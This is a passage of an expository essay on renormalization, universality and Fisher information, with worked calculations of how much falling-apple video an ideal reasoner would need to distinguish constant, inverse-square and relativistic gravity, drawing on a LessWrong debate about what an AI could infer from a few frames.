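The central limit theorem is the simplest example. The sum of many independent random quantities with the same distribution is approximately Gaussian, or bell-shaped, almost regardless of what that distribution is. Giovanni Jona-Lasinio's *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory* derives the theorem as a renormalization calculation.

Suppose a walker takes random steps along a line. A block is a pair of steps. Add the two steps together and divide by √2, which keeps the typical size the same. If p_n is the distribution after n rounds, the next one is

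p_{n+1}(x) = √2 ∫ p_n(√2x − y) p_n(y) dy

A distribution's cumulants are numbers that describe its shape. The first is the mean, the second is the variance (the square of the width), the third measures lopsidedness and the fourth measures how heavy the tails are. *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations* (2025) shows that each round multiplies the cumulant of order r by 2^(1−r/2).

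| Property of the steps | Factor per round | Factor after ten rounds (1,024 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.41 | 32 |
| Variance | 1 | 1 |
| Lopsidedness | 0.71 | 1/32 |
| Weight of the tails | 0.5 | 1/1,024 |

The mean is therefore relevant, the variance is marginal and all higher cumulants are irrelevant. A Gaussian with zero mean is a fixed point because its only non-zero cumulant is the variance.

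One walker decides each step by tossing a coin and another by rolling a die, with the steps scaled so that both have a mean of zero and a variance of one. The fourth cumulant of a single step is −2 for the coin and about −1.27 for the die. After 1,024 steps, the fourth cumulants of the total displacements, rescaled to a variance of one, are about −0.0020 and −0.0012. An observer who can't resolve single steps would have to watch some 50 million walks to distinguish this difference from chance variation.

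Two important conditions of the theorem are that the steps have finite variance and are independent. Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group*, change the rescaling and get different fixed points, called Lévy laws. Apart from the Gaussian, these have infinite variance, because rare huge steps dominate the sum. The way the probability of a huge step falls with its size remains visible at every scale, so averaging hides less. The limit can also be non-Gaussian when the quantities depend strongly on each other, as happens in magnets.

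### Why fluids behave like magnets

At most temperatures, the flow of a magnet's constants ends at a simple description of the spins. Each round makes them look more random if the magnet is hot, and more uniformly aligned if it is cold. At the critical temperature in between, patches of aligned spins come in every size, and the picture looks statistically the same after each round. According to *Law without law or "just" limit theorems?* (2018), which studies a simplified magnet, the variance of the usual block averages diverges at this temperature, so the averages can't follow a Gaussian.

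The critical state corresponds to a different kind of fixed point. Near it, a round with blocks b spins wide multiplies each small departure from the fixed point by b^y, where y depends on the direction of the departure. Directions with positive y are called relevant, because departures along them grow. A two-dimensional Ising magnet has only two relevant directions, temperature (y = 1) and an outside magnetic field (y = 15/8). There are few relevant directions because more complicated interactions generally have lower values of y, which is much the same reason that few terms survive at low energies in power counting.

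The values of y determine how the magnet behaves near its critical temperature. Let t be the distance from the critical temperature and ξ the size of the largest patches. A round divides ξ by b and multiplies t by b^y. The two changes fit together only if

ξ ∝ t^(−1/y)

The power in this formula is a critical exponent. It depends only on the fixed point, so every material whose flow passes close to the same fixed point has the same exponent.

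Some fluids and magnets behave alike near their critical points. Carbon dioxide has a critical point at about 31 °C and 73 atmospheres, where the difference between liquid and gas disappears. If we label each small region of the fluid up when it is denser than average and down when it is less dense, the fluid resembles an Ising magnet, whose atoms can point only up or down. As the fluid warms towards its critical temperature, the difference in density between liquid and gas shrinks roughly as the distance from that temperature raised to the power 0.33. The magnetization of an Ising magnet shrinks with the same exponent as the magnet nears its own critical temperature.

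Some properties still vary between systems. The critical temperature is different for each substance and has to be measured. Magnets whose atoms can point in any direction have a slightly different exponent, about 0.37, because their symmetry is different. An observer can therefore learn about the symmetry and the number of dimensions from careful measurements of exponents, but cannot use them to distinguish carbon dioxide from a magnet with the same symmetry.

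### Universality and decoupling

Decoupling concerns a heavy particle in a single theory, and it requires the energy of the process to be far below the particle's mass. Universality, in which theories with different constituents behave the same way at large scales, doesn't require such a gap. A magnet at its critical point shows this, because its fluctuations come in every size.

*Renormalization for Philosophers* (Butterfield and Bouatta, 2014) discusses why the successful theories of particle physics are renormalizable. Until the 1970s this looked like luck. Wilson's approach leads us to expect it, because any other interactions that exist at very high energies become insignificant at the energies experiments can reach.

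Decoupling makes the low-energy theory easier for a strong reasoner to guess, since someone who knows the light particles and their symmetries can write down nearly all the terms that matter. But a successful guess provides hardly any evidence about the deeper theory, because a great many deeper theories would have led to the same result. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio between two of these theories (how much more probable the data are under one than under the other) stays close to one.

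Philosophers disagree about what universality implies. Butterfield and Bouatta equate it with multiple realizability, the idea that different underlying systems can have the same higher-level property, and think it poses no threat to the view that higher-level theories reduce to lower-level ones. *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (Freeborn 2024) contrasts this with Robert Batterman's view that microscopic laws can't fully account for some large-scale behaviour. The dispute makes little difference to what an observer can infer, because even if large-scale behaviour follows entirely from small-scale laws, many different laws can produce the same behaviour.

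### How much information remains

Fisher information makes this loss measurable. Suppose a theory contains a constant θ and gives a probability P(x|θ) for each possible observation x. The Fisher information about θ is

I(θ) = −Σ P(x|θ) × ∂² log P(x|θ)/∂θ²

where the sum runs over all possible observations. It measures how sharply, on average, the data pin down the constant. If a small change in θ makes the observed data much less probable, the information is high, and if it hardly affects their probability, the information is near zero. An unbiased estimate of θ can't have a typical error smaller than 1/√I. Information from independent observations adds up. One length measurement with a typical error of 1 millimetre gives one unit of information per square millimetre, so a hundred measurements give a hundred units and reduce the error to 0.1 millimetres.

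For a theory with several constants, the Fisher information is a matrix. Its large eigenvalues correspond to combinations of constants that the data determine well, called stiff, and its small eigenvalues to combinations that the data hardly constrain, called sloppy.

Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, calculated how these eigenvalues change when an observer sees less detail. They began with particles that all start at the same place and hop along a line. Seven constants give the rates at which a particle stays put or moves up to three places left or right. The researchers set every constant to 1/7 and calculated how well an observer could infer the constants from the density of particles after one to seven hops.

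After one hop, all seven eigenvalues are equal, because the density at each place directly reveals one constant. After more hops they spread apart. The formula that Machta and colleagues derive for late times gives these changes when the number of hops rises a hundredfold:

| What the combination of constants controls | Change in information |
|---|---|
| Creation or loss of particles | 1,000 times more |
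| Drift | 10 times more |
| Diffusion constant (how fast the particles spread) | 10 times less |
| Lopsidedness of the spread | 1,000 times less |
| Weight of the tails | 100,000 times less |

This is why one diffusion equation describes many different substances. Machta and colleagues point out that the bond angle of a water molecule can't be inferred from a diffusion measurement, and isn't needed to predict diffusion once the diffusion constant has been measured.

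Their other model was an Ising magnet of 64 by 64 spins at its critical temperature. They gave it 13 constants, a magnetic field and 12 couplings between nearby spins, and coarsened the view by hiding half of the remaining spins at each step. With every spin visible, two combinations of constants had large eigenvalues, one corresponding to temperature and the other to the field, while the rest had smaller, roughly similar ones. As they hid more spins, the two large eigenvalues hardly changed and the others shrank at different rates. According to Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, each step in this model multiplies the information about any irrelevant direction by 2^(y−1). The information halves at each step for a direction with y = 0 and falls by seven-eighths for one with y = −2. After six steps, 64 of the 4,096 spins are still visible,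 and the information about a y = −2 direction has fallen to about four millionths of its original value.

Raju, Machta and Sethna (2018), in *Information loss under coarse-graining*, derived the pattern mathematically. Coarse-graining preserves information about relevant constants, while information about irrelevant ones shrinks at rates that the renormalization group predicts. In one example, they record a randomly moving particle's position only once every n steps, which multiplies the information about the cumulant of order r by n^(1−r). Information about the mean (r = 1) doesn't change, because the average drift depends only on where the path starts and ends. Information about the variance (r = 2) falls to 1/n of its original value, because only one in every n data points remains.

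Suppose a microscopic step in a liquid lasts about 10⁻¹³ seconds. A video with 30 frames a second then records one position for every 3 × 10¹¹ steps. The information about lopsidedness falls by a factor of about 10²³, and the information about the tails by about 10³⁵. These factors assume the camera records positions perfectly.

Raju and colleagues assume that the constants flow in a simple, linear way, and they leave out quantum systems, so their proof does not directly cover the Standard Model. In *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015), Transtrum, Machta and colleagues note that changing a constant's units, for example from hertz to kilohertz, changes the eigenvalues without changing any prediction. The rates at which information contracts are more meaningful than any single eigenvalue.

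### Renormalization as inference in reverse

Coarse-graining can't simply be reversed, because many fine patterns produce the same coarse one. For example, majority rule reduces the 512 possible patterns of a block of nine spins to two possible values. *Journey from the Wilson exact RG towards the Wegner-Morris Fokker-Planck RG* (2025) explains that an inverse procedure therefore has to use inference to generate the fine patterns that could have produced a given coarse one.

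*Functional Renormalization Group as a Ricci Flow* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by David Berman and Marc Klinger that treats Bayesian inference as the inverse of a renormalization flow. Coarse-graining makes rival theories harder to tell apart, and new data have the opposite effect. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) applies the same idea to neural networks, using Fisher information instead of distance to measure scale. On this view, a learner first determines the constants that matter most at large scales and discovers the finest details last, if at all.

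*Informational and algebraic renormalization group* (2026) introduces a measure of the short-distance information that coarse-graining discards and proves that this measure changes in only one direction as coarse-graining continues. This makes the irreversibility of coarse-graining precise in a broader setting, but doesn't change what an observer of everyday events could learn.

How much information an observer loses also depends on which constant they want to know. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026) considers a detector that records only whether each event falls above or below the expected value. For a Gaussian distribution, the detector keeps 2/π, or about 64 per cent, of the information about small shifts in the centre. It keeps none of the information about the width, because half the events fall on each side however wide the distribution is. An instrument whose blur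 is ten times the width of the distribution still keeps about 1 per cent of the information about the centre.

The difference between partial and total loss of information matters for the third premise of the argument in the first section, that no reasoner can learn from data what the data do not depend on. More observations can make up for a 99 per cent loss, but not for a total one. Universality usually preserves a little information about irrelevant constants, so it rarely makes inference impossible in principle. But when the loss is a factor of 10³⁵, the difference has no practical importance.

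### Brownian motion

Brownian motion looks like a counterexample to the decoupling of scales. The equations for flowing water treat it as a continuous substance with a density and a viscosity, not as a collection of atoms. Yet physicists used the motion of small grains in water to show that atoms exist and to count them.

In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown looked through a microscope at tiny particles from pollen grains in water and saw them jiggle without stopping. In 1905 Einstein explained that water molecules hit each particle from all sides and that the blows don't quite cancel. For a particle of radius a in a liquid with viscosity η and absolute temperature T, he derived the diffusion constant

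D = RT / (6πηaN)

R is the gas constant, which anyone can find by measuring the pressure and volume of a gas. N is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a mole, a standard amount of substance. An observer who measures D, η, a and T can solve for N. Jean Perrin did this with grains of resin a few years later and estimated N at around 7 × 10²³, against the modern value of 6.02 × 10²³. His work helped persuade Wilhelm Ostwald, a leading chemist who had doubted that atoms were real.

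The method works because it measures fluctuations instead of averages. The average force of the molecules on a resting grain is zero whatever the value of N, but the fluctuations depend on N. Suppose all matter came in finer pieces, so that N was larger while R, the temperature and the water's viscosity stayed the same. The grain would move less, because the typical thermal energy of a molecule or a grain is proportional to RT/N. If matter were continuous, the grain wouldn't jiggle at all.

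Strandkvist, Chvykov and Tikhonov (2020), in *Beyond RG*, argue that every effective theory begins with a choice of question, and that this choice determines which details the theory can ignore. For example, we can ignore Avogadro's number if we ask only how water flows through a pipe, but not if we ask how much a small grain jiggles.

This is consistent with the results on information. The diffusion constant D sets the variance of the grain's random walk, and variance is marginal, so an observer who waits long enough can measure it well. With 200 independent displacements, the statistical error in D is about 10 per cent. The observer learns how many molecules make up a mole, but the details of each collision disappear, as they do for the coin and the die. Even that number can't be inferred from the jiggling alone, since Einstein had to assume that the grain and the molecules share thermal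 energy in the same way.

People also needed a microscope to see Brownian motion. A grain one thousandth of a millimetre across moves about its own width in a second. A grain a tenth of a millimetre across, just big enough to see with the naked eye, moves less than a thousandth of its width in the same time. Dust in a sunbeam moves far more, but mostly because of air currents.

The blue sky is a better everyday example because its light is visible to the unaided eye. Perfectly smooth air would send no sunlight sideways, since the light scattered by neighbouring regions would cancel. The sky is bright because air molecules are spread unevenly, so its light comes from fluctuations, as the jiggling does. Using this light to count molecules, though, takes careful measurements and a theory of scattering.

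A falling apple is much too heavy to show anything similar. At room temperature, its random thermal speed is about 0.2 nanometres per second, which shifts it by roughly the width of an atom over a one-metre fall. The random variation in a video of the fall comes largely from the light and the camera's sensor, which the section on quantum mechanics discusses.

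## How much video would separate rival theories of gravity

Video of a falling apple can distinguish two theories of gravity only if they predict different motion. Gravity that weakens with height and gravity of constant strength predict very slightly different positions for the apple, as do Einstein's theory and Newton's. An observer with enough video could therefore tell these theories apart in principle. A short calculation gives the amount needed.

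### Evidence per measurement

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

If two theories start out equally probable and the data are 100 times more probable under one of them, the odds become 100 to 1 in its favor. Alan Turing used this rule in his wartime codebreaking, as his assistant I. J. Good recounts in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* (Good 1979). Turing worked with the logarithm of this factor, here 100, which Good calls the weight of evidence. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the weights from independent measurements add up. When measurements are not independent, each one contributes only the evidence that earlier ones did not, as Good (2003) explains in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, so an exact copy of an earlier frame adds nothing.

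Suppose two theories, A and B, predict positions for the apple that differ by δ, and each measurement has a random, bell-shaped error of typical size σ. If A is true, a reading misses A's prediction by some error e and misses B's by δ + e. The natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio in A's favour is then

[(δ + e)² − e²] / 2σ² = δ²/2σ² + δe/σ²

The error e averages to zero, so each measurement adds δ²/2σ² to the log odds on average. Odds of 100 to 1 have a natural logarithm of about 4.6, so an observer who starts with even odds needs about 9.2 × σ²/δ² measurements to reach them. If the predictions differ by as much as the typical error, nine or ten measurements are enough. If they differ by a thousandth of the error, it takes about nine million.

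Any one set of measurements can provide much more or less evidence than the average. Turing found that the variance of the weight of evidence is twice its mean, which Good calls "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics" because it implies that evidence can easily favour the wrong theory. An observer who collects enough data to expect odds of 100 to 1 still has about a 6 per cent chance of getting data that favour the false theory. Strongly misleading data are rarer. Turing also noticed that the expected likelihood ratio against a true theory is exactly one, so the chance that the data favour a false theory by 100 to 1 or more is at most 1 per cent.

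Better reasoning cannot beat this limit, because the likelihood ratio depends only on the theories and the readings. *Applications of Information Theory* (2016) proves this in the form of Stein's lemma. If the rate at which a test may wrongly reject theory A is fixed, the best possible test's chance of wrongly accepting A falls roughly as e^(−ND), where N is the number of measurements and D is the average weight of evidence from each. For bell-shaped errors, D is δ²/2σ².

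Enhancing the video first doesn't help either. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) describes the data-processing inequality, which says that transforming data cannot increase how well an observer can distinguish two probability distributions. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) notes that processing can still make a calculation feasible or reduce the impact of noise, but it cannot replace relevant data.

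Intelligence still makes a large difference below the limit. A good reasoner thinks of more theories, calculates their predictions correctly and notices which parts of an image matter. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a LessWrong post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, uses the term "maximum inference" for the most that anyone could learn from given data. For example, if you know only that someone has three siblings, the first male and the second female, no amount of intelligence will tell you the sex of the third. The author also expects any real system to fall well short of the maximum, since data can fully determine an answer that would take an impractical amount of computing to find, a fact that encryption relies on. The calculations below assume the reasoner has unlimited computing power.

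### What three frames contain

A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels has 307,200 pixels, each with an 8-bit value for red, green and blue. Three frames contain about 22 million bits before compression. Under Yudkowsky's limit, each bit can rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so three frames could in principle pick out one possibility among 2 to the power of 22 million. Moving the odds between two theories from even to 100 to 1 takes fewer than seven bits.

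His other limits, on redundant and uncorrelated bits, reduce the total. Apart from the apple, the three frames are nearly identical, and many of the bits left after compression are uncorrelated with gravity. If random flicker in the camera changes each value by about one brightness level, it adds roughly two bits to each of the 921,600 values in a frame. That adds nearly two million bits per frame that no method can compress and that are unrelated to gravity. titotal gives the example of a 400-megapixel camera in a pitch-black room with its lens cap on, which captures hardly more useful information than a Game Boy's camera would.

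Yudkowsky warns against assuming that a limit must be low just because it exists. A supernova's power is limited, he writes, but a flame-retardant jumpsuit won't protect anyone from it. The warning is fair, but we can calculate the limit for a particular pair of theories, and it can be very low.

Three frames still contain a lot of information. titotal accepts that even one image rules out an enormous number of possible worlds, and sketches how a second could reveal a solid object. If the apple rotates a little between the images, points near its centre move more than points near its edge, and some markings vanish at one side while new ones appear at the other. Nothing similar happens outside the red region. A sphere turning in three dimensions explains all these observations.

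The formula for evidence confirms that three frames are also enough to show acceleration. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the apple's positions at intervals of a thirtieth of a second, then x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ is zero at constant speed and about 11 millimetres in free fall. With an error of 1 millimetre in each position, the sum has a typical error of about 2.4 millimetres, so the expected weight of evidence is about 10. This corresponds to odds of roughly 20,000 to 1 for free fall over constant speed. The evidence supports Newton's and Einstein's theories, but also every other theory in which the apple speeds up at this rate.

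The same frames provide little information about constants. Even an observer who knows the scale of the picture and the time between frames can determine the apple's acceleration only to within about 20 per cent. Without that knowledge, the observer cannot express the acceleration in metres and seconds, because a small apple near the camera can look the same as a large one farther away.

People disagree about whether a mind with no experience of our world would get even this far. titotal assumes that the AI can work out the file format. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* doubts that it could infer three dimensions, since the changing markings imply a solid object only to someone who understands how light interacts with things. A LessWrong commenter, however, considers inferring the laws of physics from a single frame "barely superhuman".

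The commenter's early steps are plausible. A reasoner could notice that the data nearly repeat every three values and again after every row, and guess that they form a grid with three channels. It could then try simple programs that might have produced the grid. A program that draws a few lit shapes in three-dimensional space needs geometry but hardly any physics, and it can describe a photograph of an apple more compactly than a program that paints flat patches of colour. A 2022 LessWrong contest lends some support to this. The organiser published an unexplained binary file, and participants worked out the rule behind it within two days. But that file was a plain list of numbers in a standard format. Most video formats store each frame partly as changes from other frames, which makes the structure harder to find.

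Even if all of this works, it gives the reasoner a picture of a scene rather than a theory of gravity. The commenter is unsure whether the analysis would yield a complete set of physical laws or something closer to Newtonian mechanics. The later steps also depend on the colours of light, covered in the next two sections, rather than on the apple's fall.

### Constant gravity and the inverse-square law

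Each additional frame of the same fall adds less new information. In *That Alien Message*, the fourth grid adds little because third derivatives (changes in acceleration) don't seem to matter in the aliens' physics. titotal asks what frame 2,001 could reveal that the first 2,000 didn't. Extra frames do make the measured positions more precise, though, so the question is how precise those measurements must be to reveal the form of the law.

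In Newton's theory, gravity gets stronger as the apple approaches the Earth's centre, which is R = 6,371 kilometres away. Over one metre the increase is about three parts in ten million. Suppose gravity has the same strength g at the release point in both theories. After a fall of x, inverse-square gravity has strength g(1 + 2x/R). Since x is very nearly ½gt², the extra acceleration is g²t²/R. Integrating twice over time gives an extra distance of

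g²t⁴/12R = x²/3R

For a fall of one metre this is 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ metres, about a tenth of the wavelength of visible light.

An error of 1 millimetre in the apple's position is good for a webcam, because the apple blurs as it moves and each pixel spans about 3 millimetres if a picture 480 pixels tall covers a metre and a half. With that error, one frame at the bottom of the fall has an expected weight of evidence of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ nats. Three such frames contain 22 million raw bits, but together they would provide only about six billionths of a bit of evidence on whether gravity weakens with distance.

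Good estimates that the smallest change in evidence people can perceive multiplies the odds by about 1.26 or a little less. Even a factor of 1.26 would take about 170 million frames. Odds of 100 to 1 would take 3.4 billion, and that is the most favourable case:

| What the observer has | Frames for 100-to-1 odds | Length of video at 30 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame at the bottom of a fall; g and the start of the fall known exactly | 3.4 billion | 3.6 years |
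| Frames spread evenly over each fall; g and the start known exactly | 30 billion | 32 years |
| The same, but g has to come from the video | 370 billion | 390 years |
| The same, but g and the starting position and speed have to come from the video | 2.3 trillion | 2,400 years |

More frames are needed when they cover the whole fall, because the difference between the theories grows with the fourth power of time and early frames contain almost none of it. Still more are needed when the observer has to estimate g from the same video, because a slightly larger g under constant gravity mimics most of the effect of the inverse-square law. Looking up g in a table wouldn't solve this, because the observer would need its value at that spot to about five parts in a hundred million, and g varies by about half a per cent over the Earth's surface.

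Another rival to the inverse-square law is a force that falls as 1/r³, and titotal asks why gravity should not work that way. Over one metre, a 1/r³ law differs from the inverse-square law by half as much as constant gravity does, so telling it apart from the inverse-square law takes four times as many frames.

A longer fall would help much more than extra video of a short one. For a fall of distance x, the difference between constant and inverse-square gravity grows as x², so the number of frames needed shrinks as 1/x⁴. After a fall of 100 metres in a vacuum, the predictions differ by half a millimetre, and an observer who knew everything else could tell them apart with about 34 frames at the bottom. In air, an apple would by then be falling at about nine-tenths of its terminal speed, and drag would dominate its motion. Newton avoided the problem by comparing the fall of objects on Earth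 with the motion of the Moon, which is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre and accelerates about 3,600 times less.

### Newton and Einstein

The observer has to detect a much smaller difference to separate Newtonian gravity from general relativity. The largest relativistic ratio is GM/Rc², about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, where M and R are the Earth's mass and radius. But it mainly changes the value of g that a given mass produces, and the observer measures g directly. Most of what remains is of order v²/c², where v is the apple's speed, and this is 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ after a fall of one metre. The predicted positions therefore differ by 1 to 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, roughly a tenth of the width of a proton, depending on how the observer defines distance and time.

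With a 1-millimetre error, reaching odds of 100 to 1 between the theories would take between 2 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ frames, even if the observer knew everything else. At 30 frames a second, the video would last tens of millions of times the age of the universe. The number of frames falls with the square of the error, but an error of a thousandth of a millimetre would still require more than 10²⁰ frames.

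For practical purposes, then, video of falling apples leaves the odds between Newton and Einstein exactly where the reasoner's prior put them.

### Two apples and a blade of grass

A less ambitious goal is to learn from video that masses attract each other at all. titotal imagines two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart. By Newton's law, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which titotal gives as roughly 2 × 10⁻¹². titotal then gives the acceleration as 2 × 10⁻¹² metres per second squared, but dividing the force by 0.1 kilograms gives 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹. In a vacuum with no other forces, each apple would therefore move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, and the apples would meet after about 1.2 days. titotal's figures are a tenth of a nanometre and five days.

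Even with the correction, it would take about 330 million years of webcam video to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the apples attract each other. They draw together by only about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres while falling one metre side by side, so an observer who can measure the gap between them to 1 millimetre needs about 3 × 10¹⁷ frames.

titotal goes further and argues that two apples falling in parallel are evidence against Newtonian gravity for anyone who doesn't know about the Earth. This is too strong. Newton's law with a small enough G predicts exactly this video, so the apples count only against versions of the law with a large G. The better objection in the post is that an observer who accepts a small G must also believe in an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. How implausible that seems depends on the observer's prior.

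A blade of grass involves even more unknowns. A simple model treats the blade as a springy beam of length L, with weight w per unit of length and stiffness B. If the blade sticks out sideways and bends a little, its tip sags by a fraction wL³/8B of its length. This fraction is all a photograph shows about the forces, so doubling both the strength of gravity and the stiffness would produce the same picture. titotal notes that the observer knows neither the density of the blade nor the source of its stiffness, which lies in plant cells too small for a webcam to resolve.

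### Errors that averaging does not remove

All these frame counts assume that errors are random and independent, so they tend to cancel. If each reading also contains a constant error b, averaging N readings reduces the random error to σ/√N but leaves b unchanged.

Air resistance is an error of this kind for an observer who leaves it out. For an apple of 0.1 kilograms and about 6 centimetres across, drag shortens a one-metre fall by about 3 millimetres, more than 50,000 times the difference between constant and inverse-square gravity. To a good approximation, both effects grow as the fourth power of time, but in opposite directions, so an observer can't separate them by the shape of the curve except through even smaller corrections.

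More video can make an observer who ignores drag more confident in the wrong theory. Suppose the observer knows g and compares constant gravity with the inverse-square law using frames from the bottom of the fall. Because of drag, the apple falls less far than either theory predicts, and constant gravity fits slightly better because it predicts the shorter fall. Each frame adds about 0.00015 to the natural log of the odds for constant gravity, so after about 30,000 frames the odds favour it by 100 to 1. Without drag, the observer would need 3.4 billion frames to reach the same odds for the inverse-square law.

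An ideal reasoner would avoid this mistake by including theories with air resistance. But it would then have to estimate the strength of the drag as well, and it would remain uncertain unless it knew that strength to better than one part in 50,000, the precision needed to separate drag from the weakening of gravity. Measuring the drag to 1 per cent would still leave an error of about 0.03 millimetres. After about 1,300 frames, this error is larger than the random error of the average, and further frames bring little improvement.

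The problem is worse for the pull between two apples. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, some seven billion times the attraction between the apples. Even if the breeze blew in an independent random direction during each fall, the observer would need roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ falls to average its effect down to the size of the attraction. But wind isn't random in this way, because neighbouring apples change the flow of air around each other, and the altered flow may push them slightly together every time. titotal concludes that it is "literally impossible" to tell this push from gravity. That is true for a webcam and a pair of apples, but not for every observer.

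Henry Cavendish solved the problem in 1798 with a purpose-built experiment. He hung a rod from a wire, with a small lead ball at each end, shut the apparatus in a room to keep out draughts, and watched it through telescopes from outside. A lead ball of about 160 kilograms near each small one pulled on it with some 50,000 times the force between the apples. He then moved the large balls to the other side of the small ones, which reversed the gravitational pull but left most other forces unchanged, so the change in the rod's position came mainly from gravity. Chance footage of apples includes no such reversal to compare.

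## What everyday things reveal about relativity

Video of a falling apple cannot distinguish Einstein's theory of gravity from Newton's, but the fall does show the fact Einstein started from, that things of different weight and material fall alike. In Newton's theory, it is a coincidence that the mass gravity pulls on equals the mass that resists acceleration.

### Everything falls alike

In 1907 Einstein realised that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight. He developed this into the equivalence principle, which holds that no experiment in a small closed room can determine whether the room is at rest on the Earth or in a rocket far from any planet, accelerating at 9.8 metres per second squared. In the rocket, a released apple keeps its speed while the floor accelerates towards it, so everything seems to fall at the same rate.

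An accelerating room, a Newtonian force proportional to mass and a curved spacetime all predict that objects fall at the same rate. titotal suggests other explanations for falling. The ground might exert a constant force on every object, an unseen property like electric charge might determine the attraction, or objects might accelerate naturally unless something stops them.

A person who drops stones, coins and apples from a balcony and sees them fall together has some evidence against the idea that the pull depends on a property like charge. Every material would need to carry that property in the same proportion to its mass, so the property would in effect be mass. A single apple gives no such evidence. The idea that objects accelerate naturally is closer to Einstein than to Newton, because in general relativity no force acts on a falling apple, and the ground pushes on an apple at rest.

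Ruling out an accelerating rocket requires evidence that gravity varies from place to place. Two apples half a metre apart each fall towards the centre of the Earth, so the gap between them shrinks by about 80 nanometres during a one-metre fall. This is about 16,000 times the shrinkage caused by their pull on each other, but still far too small for a webcam to detect. Tides show the same kind of variation on a much larger scale. The Moon raises them by pulling harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side, whereas a uniformly accelerating room would have no tides. However, Newton's theory explains the tides as well as Einstein's does.

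### Curvature without relativity

Curved spacetime sounds like the distinctive part of general relativity, but Newton's gravity has a curved version too. The mathematician Élie Cartan published it in 1923, and physicists call it Newton–Cartan theory or geometrized Newtonian gravity. Let φ be the gravitational potential, a quantity that rises with height. Newton's law for a falling object is then

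d²x/dt² = −∂φ/∂x

The object's mass has cancelled, so the right-hand side is the same for everything at that place. Cartan moved it to the left:

d²x/dt² + ∂φ/∂x = 0

This has the form of the equation for the straightest possible path in a curved spacetime, with ∂φ/∂x describing the curvature's effect on the path. A falling apple follows such a path, and no force of gravity acts on it. Matter produces the curvature according to a single equation, R_tt = 4πGρ, where ρ is the density of matter and R_tt is the part of the curvature that involves only time. Electric forces cannot be described this way, because objects with different ratios of charge to mass would need different geometries.

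In Newton–Cartan theory, spacetime is curved, but space at any one moment is flat and all clocks agree. Its predictions for falling bodies are exactly Newton's. General relativity reduces to this theory as the speed of light goes to infinity, so someone who concludes from falling apples that spacetime is curved has not yet arrived at Einstein's theory, which also requires a finite speed of light.

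Relativistic effects are tiny at the scale of a room. By general relativity, a clock one metre higher than another gains about one second in 290 million years. *Relativity 4-ever?* (2021) points out that satellite navigation would not work properly without special and general relativity. The satellites' clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, and engineers build a correction into the system. A phone's owner can't detect relativity from the map, because it would show the same dot in the right place in a Newtonian world that needed no correction.

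titotal names the evidence that did separate the theories. Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (the post gives 38), and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. The naked eye can make out angles of about 60 arcseconds. Even Mercury's orbit left room for rivals. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall showed that it would fit if gravity fell with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2.

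In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky imagines another Earth where scientists accumulate many correction factors before unifying them as general relativity. These scientists insist that nobody could have reached the equations from Mercury's orbit alone, because many ad hoc theories would fit it. On our Earth, Einstein reached the equations by other means and used Mercury largely to check them. But he already had special relativity, which someone starting from everyday things would also have to infer from those things.

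### Why gravity is visible at all

The power-counting rule for effective field theories implies that gravity ought to be among the hardest things to notice. Newton's constant G has dimension −2, like Fermi's constant for the weak force, so its effects should fade at low energies. The corresponding energy scale, 1/√G, is the Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10²⁸ eV, or roughly a thousand trillion times the energy of a collision in the Large Hadron Collider. For two protons at rest, gravity is suppressed by a factor of (proton mass / Planck energy)², or about 6 × 10⁻³⁹. The electric force between them is about 10³⁶ times as strong as the gravitational force.

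Gravity is noticeable anyway because it has unlimited range and always adds up. The weak force dies away beyond about 10⁻¹⁸ metres, while gravity weakens only as the square of the distance. Electric forces also have unlimited range, but positive and negative charges cancel, whereas every one of the 3.6 × 10⁵¹ protons and neutrons in the Earth attracts the apple. If the Earth and the apple each had a surplus of one elementary charge per 10¹⁸ protons and neutrons, the electric force between them would equal the apple's weight.

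Decoupling still applies to gravity, though it hides something else. Burgess (2003), in *Quantum Gravity in Everyday Life*, treats general relativity as an effective field theory. He writes down every term that the symmetries allow and orders them by how many derivatives of the spacetime geometry they contain. The cosmological constant comes first and is extremely small. Next is the term that gives Einstein's equations, and all the others matter less at low energies. For two masses M₁ and M₂ at a distance r, the gravitational energy comes out as

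V = −(GM₁M₂/r) × [1 + λG(M₁ + M₂)/(rc²) + ξGħ/(r²c³) + …]

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and λ and ξ are calculable numbers that depend on the exact definition of V. The 1 is Newton's theory, the λ term is the first correction from general relativity, and the ξ term is the first quantum correction. Burgess gives the sizes of the two corrections at the Sun's surface as about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸⁸. At the Earth's surface the quantum correction is about 6 × 10⁻⁸⁴.

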